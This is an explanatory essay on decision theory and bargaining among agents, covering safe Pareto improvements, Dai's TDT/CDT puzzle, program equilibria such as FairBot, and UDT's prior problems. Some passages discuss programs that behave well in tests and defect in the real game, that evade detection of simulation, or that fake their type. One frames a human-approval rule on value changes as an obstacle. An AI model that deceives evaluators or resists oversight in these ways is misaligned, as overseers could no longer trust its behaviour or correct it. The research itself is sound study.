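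Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken to show another way of making conflict less damaging. The second player has an extra option that gives the first player 8 and himself 0. He would never take it, because swerving is always better for him. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff in any other outcome, so they would have more to share if the first player could pay him afterward.

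Before they play, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. They also agree on what they will then do and who will pay whom.

| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

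For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves, the second takes the extra option and the first gives him 3 of her 8. If both dare, they use a random device that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will make the same choices. If so, neither can lose from the agreement, however optimistic each was about winning. The argument also requires that nobody takes an option when another is better in every case, and that both players can bind themselves to the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements that others can check from the game's outcome.

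Anna's game has no improvement of this kind, even with side payments. Mutual swerving already gives the largest possible total, so its payoffs have to stay at 3. Any rescaling that keeps 3 fixed but changes the other payoffs will lower either the payoff of 4 or the payoff of 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting the players sell an outsider a contract tied to the result makes improvements possible in almost every game where the total payoff can vary. But this requires an outsider who is willing to buy.

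### Falling back after a clash

Another approach is for both sides to bargain as they otherwise would, but agree on a less destructive outcome if their demands clash. Two states that would otherwise go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each state the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this with programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two people each have a program choose one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

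Two people can fail to agree on a meeting slot even if their programs can read each other. Each person may expect the other to use a program that insists on its favorite slot except against a program that *always* insists on its own. The best response is to use a program that always insists. If both people do this, neither program gives in and they never meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second step. Each program has a default plan, but if both programs allow renegotiation and their defaults lead to a bad outcome, each proposes an alternative. If the proposals match, both programs follow that alternative. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Here both could propose the third slot, which would give each person 1.

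They prove that under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to fall back at least to the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In Anna's game the efficient outcomes give (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the lowest payoff for each driver is 1. Suppose when neither driver is willing to swerve, both could stop and burn enough money to leave each of them with 1. A stubborn driver who agreed to this in advance would no longer crash into Anna, and she would get 1 whether she resisted him or yielded.

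The fallback gives him no more than he would have had by giving in, which limits his incentive to be aggressive. But it doesn't remove the incentive entirely. Boris, who can't tell who will yield, used to need more than three quarters of other drivers to yield before it was worth throwing out his wheel. If the rest would now give him 1 instead of crashing into him, he needs only

4y + 1(1 − y) > 3

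which means that the fraction *y* who yield has to be above two thirds. The fallback makes a clash less harmful and may also make it more likely.

DiGiovanni's agenda lists several reasons why people might refuse a safe Pareto improvement. Those who take part might increase their demands because failing to agree would do them less harm. Those who don't take part might bargain harder against anyone they know is willing to use one. The two sides might also insist on different improvements, which would return them to the original bargaining problem.

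As a partial safeguard, an agent can make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. DiGiovanni also considers a stricter condition, that the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would stay out. It meets the first condition but fails the second. Nobody has settled which condition agents should require of each other.

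The 2024 results also assume that players commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests simultaneity may not be essential, but that this needs checking. The assumption matters because one side in a commitment race may commit before the other. Oesterheld has also pointed out that the original theory doesn't explain why a player should accept an improvement on how the players would have acted by default if some third strategy would be better for that player.

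DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't certain. An early system, or its developers, might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. That rule would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no one to approve the change. The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, therefore includes tests of whether current models make commitments that would prevent them from using these methods later.

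### What would settle the dispute

The case for Anna's policy depends partly on what makes other drivers stubborn. Her calculation uses a fixed share of stubborn drivers. But if people become stubborn because they expect others to yield, they will do so less often as they learn that many drivers resist. Anna's policy may then make stubborn drivers rarer, which would give her a stronger reason to adopt it than the table suggests. Yudkowsky's confidence makes most sense in this situation. DiGiovanni's objection is strongest if drivers commit before they know anything about Anna or anyone like her. Her policy then has no effect on how many are stubborn, and she should yield if she thinks more than two thirds of them are.

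Researchers could also test whether intelligent agents come to agree about fairness. They could set independently built AI systems to bargain over unequal stakes, before the systems had learned about each other, and measure how often their demands were incompatible. If their demands were usually compatible, probabilistic refusal would waste little. Otherwise, it would repeatedly destroy part of what the systems were bargaining over, and a reliable fallback would be more valuable. The most useful result about fallbacks would be a proof that each side still wants one when the other has already committed, or a clear example in which it doesn't.

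UDT's supporters and critics could agree on how many stubborn drivers there are, what created them and how much each policy earns, and still disagree about whether it is rational for Anna to crash into a stubborn driver. A fallback that gave her a payoff of 1 either way would make the question unimportant in practice, but only if the stubborn driver had also agreed to it.

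## Whether opponents can see how an agent decides

Anna's policy of resisting helped her because watchful drivers could tell she had it. If nobody had been able to tell, it would have deterred no one and only made her crash more often. What opponents can see affects how well a decision procedure performs and whether the agents who use it want to keep it. Dai devised a puzzle in which opponents see nothing.

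### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

Three agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each for its own benefit. Two use timeless decision theory (TDT), one uses causal decision theory (CDT), and all three know this. Someone picks two at random, and those two play once without learning whom they face. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

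The CDT agent defects. Each TDT agent expects the other TDT agent to do whatever it does, and it is equally likely to face that agent or the CDT agent. Cooperating is therefore worth

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

and defecting is worth 1, because then everyone defects. So the TDT agents cooperate and average 1.5. The CDT agent can only meet a TDT agent, so it gets 5 whenever it plays.

| Who is in the group | Each TDT agent averages | Each CDT agent averages |
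|---|---|---|
| Three TDT | 3 | – |
| Two TDT, one CDT | 1.5 | 5 |
| One TDT, two CDT | 1 | 1 |
| Three CDT | – | 1 |

In the mixed group of two TDT agents and one CDT agent, no agent wants to switch procedures. If the CDT agent switched to TDT, it would get 3 instead of 5. If a TDT agent switched to CDT, the remaining TDT agent would face only defectors and would defect too, so the agent that switched would get 1 instead of 1.5. Both procedures are therefore reflectively consistent here, even though the CDT agent earns more than three times as much as each TDT agent.

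Dai first presented the case in 2009, with slightly different payoffs, as evidence that TDT is *not* reflectively consistent. In his version, two of the agents already use TDT and a designer supplies the third. The two TDT agents read the design before they play, but they still don't know which opponent they are facing. The designer gets 5 for submitting a CDT agent and 3 for submitting a TDT agent, so even a designer who uses TDT will submit a CDT agent. For the same reason, a member of an all-TDT group would want to switch to CDT if no one else could, but once one agent has switched, the others want to keep using TDT.

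Yudkowsky suggested that the two TDT agents might defect whenever the third player is a CDT agent. They would each lose 0.5 by doing so, but a designer who foresaw it would submit a TDT agent, and everyone would get 3. Dai replied that the designer could be equally determined to submit a CDT agent anyway, which turns the problem into a game of Chicken. The threat to defect is also useless if nobody chose the CDT agent, for example because it is a random mutant.

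Yudkowsky also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it, which sometimes wins but isn't smarter than the agents it beats. He admitted that this argument needs care, because cardboard labeled "take only box B" beats causal agents in Newcomb's problem. Dai asked him whether it is better to be reflectively consistent or to win if an agent can't do both.

The puzzle later appeared in a list of open problems in the discussion of cousin_it's post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). Dai returned to that discussion 13 years later and wrote that the CDT agent should be very careful not to become a TDT agent, delegate its choices to one, or become correlated with one by accident. He asked how we can know that we aren't in the CDT agent's position, though he didn't conclude that TDT is wrong. He added that Yudkowsky had also come to think the problem might be real.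 Dai's list of unsolved problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, also includes the puzzle.

Replacing TDT with updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't help, because the agents learn nothing that they could refuse to update on. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected utility. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma value the outcomes differently, so this result doesn't apply.

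### Selection by payoff

The same thing happens in a large population. Let a share *p* of the agents use TDT and the rest use CDT, and pair them at random. A TDT agent can expect 3*p* if TDT agents cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate when *p* is above 1/3. A CDT agent then gets 5 from each TDT agent it meets and 1 from each CDT agent, for an average of

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

This exceeds the TDT agents' average by 1 + *p*.

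| Share of TDT agents | TDT agents average | CDT agents average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

With three agents, one TDT agent's departure was enough to end cooperation, but in a large population it isn't, and an agent that left alone would gain about 1 + *p*. The TDT agents stay only because each expects the others to reason as it does. If one left, all the others in its position would leave too, and everyone would get 1. In effect, they treat the choice of procedure as another Prisoner's Dilemma between twins and cooperate in it too.

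Selection doesn't depend on whether agents approve of their procedures. Suppose agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and their offspring inherit their procedures. A population that starts with 90% TDT agents will have 84% in the next generation, then 75%, 63%, 48% and 31%. At that point the TDT agents are too rare to cooperate, so everyone gets 1 and the shares stop changing. The CDT agents multiplied because TDT agents cooperated with them, but their growing share ended that cooperation and cut their average payoff from 4.6 to 1.

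Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that TDT agents could agree to stop cooperating as soon as defectors reached a noticeable share. This would halt the decline, but if they stopped when TDT agents still made up 95% of the population, each would get a payoff of 1 per game instead of 2.85.

Within any mixed group, CDT agents do at least as well as TDT agents, so selection within groups favors CDT. But agents earn 3 each in a group of only TDT agents and 1 each in a group of only CDT agents, so selection between groups could favor TDT. Training can also reward individual payoffs. In an initial experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* found that reward training in these games made a language model more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion.

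### When the types are visible

If the three agents can now see each other's types, a TDT agent cooperates with the other TDT agent, and each gets 3. It defects against the CDT agent, and each gets 1. The TDT agents therefore average 2, while the CDT agent gets 1 every time. The CDT agent now wants to become a TDT agent, because it would get 3 if the others could see that it was one.

| | Types hidden | Types visible |
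|---|---|---|
| Each of the two TDT agents averages | 1.5 | 2 |
| The CDT agent averages | 5 | 1 |
| The CDT agent after switching to TDT | 3 | 3 |

In a large population with visible types, where *p* is the share of TDT agents, a TDT agent averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* and a CDT agent gets 1. TDT agents lead by 2*p* however rare they are, so selection by payoff favors them from the start. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* explains that visibility gives an updateless agent a similar advantage in Chicken over opponents who update. The agent has no such advantage over another updateless agent.

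Recognizing a defector doesn't help cooperators if they can't give to each other without also giving to it. Suppose three agents can see how each other decide, and each can either give 3 to each of the others or keep 2 for itself. Three TDT agents all give, and each gets 6. If one of the three always keeps, the two TDT agents still give, since each then gets 3 from the other instead of the 2 it would get if both kept. The third agent gets 3 from each of them plus the 2 it keeps, for a total of 8. It would get only 6 as a TDT agent, so it has no reason to change. Neither does a TDT agent, which would get 2 instead of 3 if it switched to always keeping, because the remaining TDT agent would then keep too.

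This is Dai's puzzle with nothing hidden. The TDT agents could refuse to give unless all three agents do. Carrying out this threat would leave each of them 1 worse off and the third agent with 2, so the third agent would prefer to give too, if it could respond to the threat.

### The evolution of preferences

Economists have studied a similar question using models in which preferences evolve, rather than decision procedures. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces this method, called the indirect evolutionary approach, to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's work in 1992. Players act on their preferences, the results determine how many offspring they have, and the offspring inherit the preferences. A preference for something other than having offspring can therefore spread.

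For example, suppose the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are numbers of offspring, and some players enjoy mutual cooperation so much that they value it at 6 instead of 3. Cooperating is now their best response to a cooperator, because defecting would give them only 5. Defecting is still their best response to a defector. If players can see each other's preferences, two of these players can cooperate and have 3 offspring each. When one of them meets a selfish player, both defect and have 1 each. Visible TDT agents get the same results, although every player in this example makes an ordinary best response.

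If preferences are hidden, these players must make up a larger share of the population than TDT agents would need to before they cooperate. When a share *p* of the population has the preference and cooperates, they value cooperating at 6*p* and defecting at 1 + 4*p*, so they cooperate only if *p* is above one half. When they do cooperate, selfish players have more offspring, as in the hidden version of Dai's puzzle.

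Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general case for players from a single population. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to players from separate populations. An outcome is stable if new preferences that appear in small numbers can't displace it. The conditions below apply when players don't randomize:

| How often players see each other's preferences | Condition on a stable outcome |
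|---|---|
| Always | No other outcome may be better for one player without being worse for another |
| Almost always | No other outcome may be better for every player |
| Almost never | It must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are offspring |
| Never | A strict Nash equilibrium, or the only one, can be stable |

A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who changed only their own choice would do worse. The conditions in the first three rows are necessary but not sufficient for an outcome to be stable.

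In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no outcome meets both the second and third conditions. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would have more offspring if they cooperated. Visibility therefore affects which behavior can survive. In one example from the 2018 paper, an outcome is stable when preferences are hidden but can become unstable if players have any chance, however small, of seeing them. Newcomers can act like everyone else except when they recognize each other, and gain by cooperating in those few encounters.

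*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* finds that when players can also choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor efficient ones always prevail.

### Programs that read each other

The strongest kind of visibility is access to the opponent's code. In a program game, such as the one about meeting slots, each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a combination of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

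His example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Others had described the same idea in the 1980s, and the program is now called CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. Once the other side can read what a player submits, he doesn't need TDT to cooperate. A player who follows CDT will also submit CliqueBot if he expects to face it, because his choice of program causes the other program to cooperate.

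According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs can achieve in equilibrium any combination of payoffs that players could produce by choosing independently and that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can be sure of getting when the others try to keep that player's payoff as low as possible, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

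Visible code can sustain cooperation, but it can also sustain many other outcomes. Suppose the first player's program cooperates half the time and the second player's always cooperates, but each defects if the other player submits a different program. The first player averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 and the second averages 1.5. Neither can gain by changing programs, because the other's program would then defect, leaving them with at most 1. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Players who can read each other's code can therefore enforce many agreements, but they still have to choose one, and they may bargain over that as fiercely as players in Chicken.

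CliqueBot has a practical weakness. If two people write it slightly differently, their programs will defect against each other, although both people wanted to cooperate. CliqueBot rewards by procedure in the sense discussed earlier, because its choice depends on how the other program is written and not just on what it does.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical code with a test of behavior. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

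The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that they might wait for each other forever or both give up. If each ran the other's code instead of looking for a proof, the simulations would never end.

Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and write □*P* for the statement that *P* has a proof. If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The formal system can establish this from FairBot's code, so it can prove

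□P → P

which means "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Löb's theorem says that whenever the system can prove a statement of this form, it can prove *P* itself. A proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation in its discussion of whether two FairBots form an equilibrium.

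There is no equally good argument for mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, and nothing in its code makes it defect in response to a proof that it will.

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot that different people have written. Let *A* say that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* that the second cooperates with the first. The programs' code gives □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. If "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then so do *A* and *B* separately, which makes both true. So the system can prove

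□(A and B) → (A and B)

and by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". The two versions can be in different programming languages, and they needn't even use exactly the same formal system.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it gets 3 from them when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this weakness. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof uses a formal system slightly stronger than Peano Arithmetic, because it has to establish that certain proofs don't exist, which Peano Arithmetic can't do for its own proofs.

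| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Taking 5 from a harmless program could help protect cooperation, though it may seem greedy. In a population of FairBots, programs that always cooperate earn as much as FairBots do, so they could become common by chance. Programs that always defect could then exploit them. An unconditional cooperator would earn nothing in a population of PrudentBots. Even so, Barasz and colleagues ran into several obstacles when looking for a useful sense in which one program of this type is best.

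A real program can't search through proofs forever. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. They call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They left open how it would do against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect.

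*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot in a specific formal system where the two actions play symmetrical roles. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, even though each can read the other's code.

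### Running the opponent's code

Proofs are impractical if the opponent is something like a large neural network, whose behavior nobody knows how to derive from its code, but it may still be possible to run the opponent. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating anything, and the programs earlier in the chain then cooperate too.

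The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. If ε is 5%, a program that always defects averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 against it. This is more than 1 but much less than the 3 the defector could have earned by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues point out that this method fails with three or more players. A program that simulates two opponents starts two chains of simulations, each of which can branch again, and if ε is small, the number of simulations may grow without limit. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent would avoid this. But if the simulated player defects, the program can't tell whether that player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third player, so it may punish the wrong player.

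They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation to run. Each program can then simulate every other player and still finish. With the shared sequence, their programs can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, except for borderline cases where a player gets no more than their minimax payoff. They also prove that no program of this general type can reach all of these outcomes without the shared sequence.

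*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write programs for these games and found that the models developed ways to analyze an opponent's code and adapted their strategies in response.

### Partial and faked visibility

Most opponents know something about how an agent decides, but not everything. Suppose that in Dai's large population, two players who meet see each other's types with probability *v*, and otherwise neither sees anything. While TDT agents are common enough to cooperate with strangers, they lead by 2*p* when types are visible and trail by 1 + *p* when they aren't. They do better overall if

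2pv > (1 + p)(1 − v)

which means that *v* has to be above (1 + *p*)/(1 + 3*p*).

| Share of TDT agents | Visibility they need to outearn CDT agents |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 40% | 64% |
| Below 1/3 | Any above zero |

The last row differs because TDT agents don't cooperate with strangers when they are that rare, so they lose nothing when types are hidden. If visibility is two thirds or more, selection by payoff will spread TDT from any starting share. If it is below one half, the TDT share will settle at around a third. Between these levels, the result can depend on TDT's starting share. At 60% visibility, for example, TDT takes over only if it starts with more than half the population.

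Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which partial visibility adds no new equilibrium outcomes. In their model, a program receives probabilities about which program it faces, rather than its opponent's code. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program they might submit, they could substitute one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they prefer. If both players can do this, and they don't randomize over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

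The condition covers cases where a player learns a lot about an opponent but not how it will act in the real game. Suppose players can test each other's programs on sample situations but can't read the code. A player can write a program that behaves perfectly in every sample and defects in the real game. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. Simulation has the same weakness, and Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that they can't detect when they are being simulated.

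Less extreme cases are more encouraging. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that with greater transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation and selection by payoff produced more of it. But they don't claim that more information always helps. More information makes deviations easier to detect, but it also changes what the programs respond to, and it is an open question whether every outcome possible with less information remains possible with more.

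An agent gains by faking its type exactly where honest signals work well. In a population that is 90% TDT agents with visible types, TDT agents get an average payoff of 2.8 and CDT agents get 1. A single CDT agent that could pass for a TDT agent would average 4.6. It would do better by becoming a TDT agent only if the disguise reduced its payoff by more than 1.8. As disguises spread, looking like a TDT agent becomes weaker evidence of being one. If fewer than a third of the agents that look like TDT agents are genuine, the genuine ones will stop cooperating even with each other.

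An agent may also want to look like a CDT agent. Dai suggested that a TDT agent in his puzzle might avoid being singled out for punishment by rewriting itself so thoroughly that nobody could distinguish it from one that had always used CDT. One reply was that the others might then suspect every apparent CDT agent of having done this and treat them all accordingly.

### What would settle the dispute

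The most useful measurement would be how often agents of a given kind can tell what an opponent will do. With these payoffs, TDT agents need to see their opponents' types between half and two thirds of the time to outearn CDT agents, once they are common enough to cooperate with strangers. Two small programs may be able to read each other well enough. Nobody has shown that people or large neural networks can read opponents this reliably when the opponents are trying to deceive them.

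Researchers could test deception with a tournament in which language models write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They would vary how much of its opponent's code each program sees and let programs multiply according to their payoffs. Some models would try to write programs that pass their opponents' checks and then defect. If these deceptive programs took over even when all code was visible, proofs like FairBot's would have little bearing on practical agents. If cooperative programs kept them out while seeing only part of their code, causal agents would have a good reason to adopt a cooperative procedure instead of imitating one.

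It would also help to know where defectors come from, as with stubborn drivers, because refusing to cooperate in mixed groups can deter only the defectors that somebody chooses to create.

None of this would show which of Dai's three agents is rational, because the two sides would still measure winning differently.

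## Which prior to keep and how long to think first

An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) endorses whatever policy looks best from its prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the agent will play badly and keep endorsing its policy. Suppose Anna thinks half the drivers she meets in Chicken are stubborn, meaning they throw out their steering wheels whatever she would do. She expects to average 1.5 by resisting and 1 by yielding, so she resists. If 80% of drivers are really stubborn, she averages only 0.6. But she doesn't wish for a different policy, because resisting is still worth 1.5 according to her prior.

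Anna would lose less from this mistake if she used Yudkowsky's method of swerving just under three quarters of the time. She would average about 1.2 against the same drivers, which is more than she would get by yielding.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If Anna starts out sure that 80% of drivers are stubborn, she yields. Watchful and stubborn drivers then all throw out their wheels, so she can't learn how many of each there are and correct her prior. If only 10% are stubborn, she will keep getting 1 when she could have had 2.7. She could find out by resisting for a few games, and under UDT she would do so if her prior gave enough weight to the possibility that stubborn drivers are rare.

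### Learning from past games

UDT allows Anna to use her experience, because "resist until more than two thirds of drivers seem to be stubborn" is a policy. Whether that policy is good depends on what the other drivers respond to.

If each watchful driver works out what Anna would do given the games she has actually played, she should use her record, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging should use the demonstration flips when Omega does. Suppose she starts out thinking every share of stubborn drivers from 0 to 1 is equally likely. While she resists, only stubborn drivers throw out their wheels, so after seeing *k* of *n* drivers do it, she estimates their share as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the true share is 80%, her estimate will typically pass two thirds after about three games, and she will start to yield.

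But a group of drivers who know that Anna learns this way can take advantage of it if they share their winnings and expect to play her many times. The first two throw out their wheels and crash into her, even though they aren't stubborn. Her estimate rises to 3/4, so she yields from then on. The group loses 6 points in the crashes, because each driver gets 0 instead of 3. It then gets 4 from every game instead of 3, so it is ahead after seven more games. Anna won't discover the trick, because everyone throws out their wheel against a driver who yields.

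She can protect herself by learning more slowly. Suppose she gives her initial estimate of one half as much weight as a certain number of past games:

| Weight of her initial estimate | Staged crashes needed to make her yield | Cost to the group | Points she loses before yielding, if 80% really are stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 games | 2 | 6 | About 1 |
| 20 games | 11 | 33 | About 10 |
| 200 games | 101 | 303 | About 100 |

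The slower she learns, the more the trick costs the group, but the more she loses if her initial estimate was wrong. Under UDT, she learns at whatever speed looks best from her prior. That speed depends on how likely she thinks it is that such a group exists, and she could be wrong about that too.

### Soto's trade-off

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face this kind of trade-off with every piece of information. Responding to information helps an agent act well in its situation, but others who can foresee the response may be able to use it against the agent. In Chicken, for example, a driver who always waits to see what the other driver does will never crash, but she lets the other driver decide who swerves.

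Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then chose which information to use, other agents could still influence that choice, because it would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the choice didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would just be updateless.

Soto sometimes described an updateless agent as scared to learn more, a description Yudkowsky said he didn't recognize. An updateless agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, he argued, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The only exception he allowed was when another agent perversely punishes others just for knowing something, even though doing so harms the punisher.

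A variation on one of Soto's examples shows why Yudkowsky's reply is plausible. Suppose an agent will face the $10 version of counterfactual mugging and will also appear on a quiz show, where she can win $20 by saying how Omega's coin landed. She learns the result before either event.

| Where she acts on the result | Expected from Omega | Expected from the quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | $0 | $20 | $20 |
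| In neither | $45 | $10 | $55 |
| Only in the quiz | $45 | $20 | $65 |

The best policy is to learn the result, use it in the quiz and pay Omega anyway. UDT recommends this, and knowing the result does the agent no harm.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the problem is that it must decide from its prior which actions may depend on which information. This is easy in the quiz example because the agent knows exactly what she will face. Usually an agent doesn't know what situations it will face or what a given fact will be useful for. Agents with different priors will also make different decisions about what to respond to, and may then clash, as Anna and Boris did.

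One reader argued that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what it would have done without the information. This is true if we judge the agent's policy by its prior. But Soto worries that the prior may be a poor guide, especially if the agent settled on its policy early. For example, someone who commits to being aggressive after thinking about commitment races for three seconds doesn't know what she is overlooking.

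Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to avoid these failures. Soto doubts it, because some tasks get harder as the agents involved become more capable. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat a person, but not a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate.

He is also unsure which kind of agent would last longer. Gamblers who stake everything to maximize their expected wealth tend to go broke, and an updateless agent that bets everything on its prior may too. But an agent that always responds to what others do may lose its resources to people who exploit it.

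### Out-thinking the predictor

An agent can also lose by acting on something it has worked out for itself. Gary Drescher's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't fully simulate the agent, but it can reason about how the agent decides. The agent can simulate the predictor and so calculate what is in box B before choosing.

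If the agent calculates the predictor's prediction and treats the answer as settled, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the answer is. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent's code, by reasoning that Dai set out in the discussion of cousin_it's post. UDT 1.1 doesn't update on observations, but it does act on the results of its own calculations, so an agent that uses it and has enough computing power will calculate the prediction and then take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that didn't act on the calculation could have had $1,000,000.

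Nesov objected that this predictor is no better than a rock. Its prediction doesn't depend on what the agent decides, so the agent loses only by stipulation. Drescher replied that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in the sense UDT used at the time, but that this might be the wrong sense of dependence. Dai later added that the predictor isn't a rock, because it reaches its prediction by reasoning about the agent. Dai seems right, since the same reasoning would lead to a different prediction about an agent that would ignore the calculation.

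A reader suggested that the agent could avoid the problem by not calculating the prediction. In reply, cousin_it said the challenge was to find a general theory that would give the right answer automatically, not just to solve this one case, and that existing versions of UDT didn't specify when to stop thinking.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a formal model with a related problem. The agent acts on what it can prove about its options. It can prove that taking one box would get it nothing, but not that doing so would get it $1,000,000. This asymmetry is worrying, even if one could argue that the agent should then take both boxes because its formal system can't establish that the predictor's formal system is consistent.

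The agent doesn't have to remain ignorant in this case either. It could first adopt a policy of taking one box whatever it calculates, and then calculate the prediction out of curiosity. The problem would then be much like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But the agent has to adopt the policy before the calculation influences it, and the predictor must be able to tell that the agent will do so.

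### A digit of pi

Omega can also run counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega didn't choose that digit in order to cheat the agent. Odd counts as heads and even as tails, and the stakes are Nesov's original $100 and $10,000. An agent who has no idea what the digit is should give odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with a coin.

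Now the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. If she acts on this result, she will refuse to pay, since she is certain that refusing saves her $100. She has observed nothing new about the world, but the calculation changed her probabilities and her choice just as seeing the coin did in the original problem. To keep the policy worth $4,950, she would have to be logically updateless, which means choosing without relying on some of what she has worked out.

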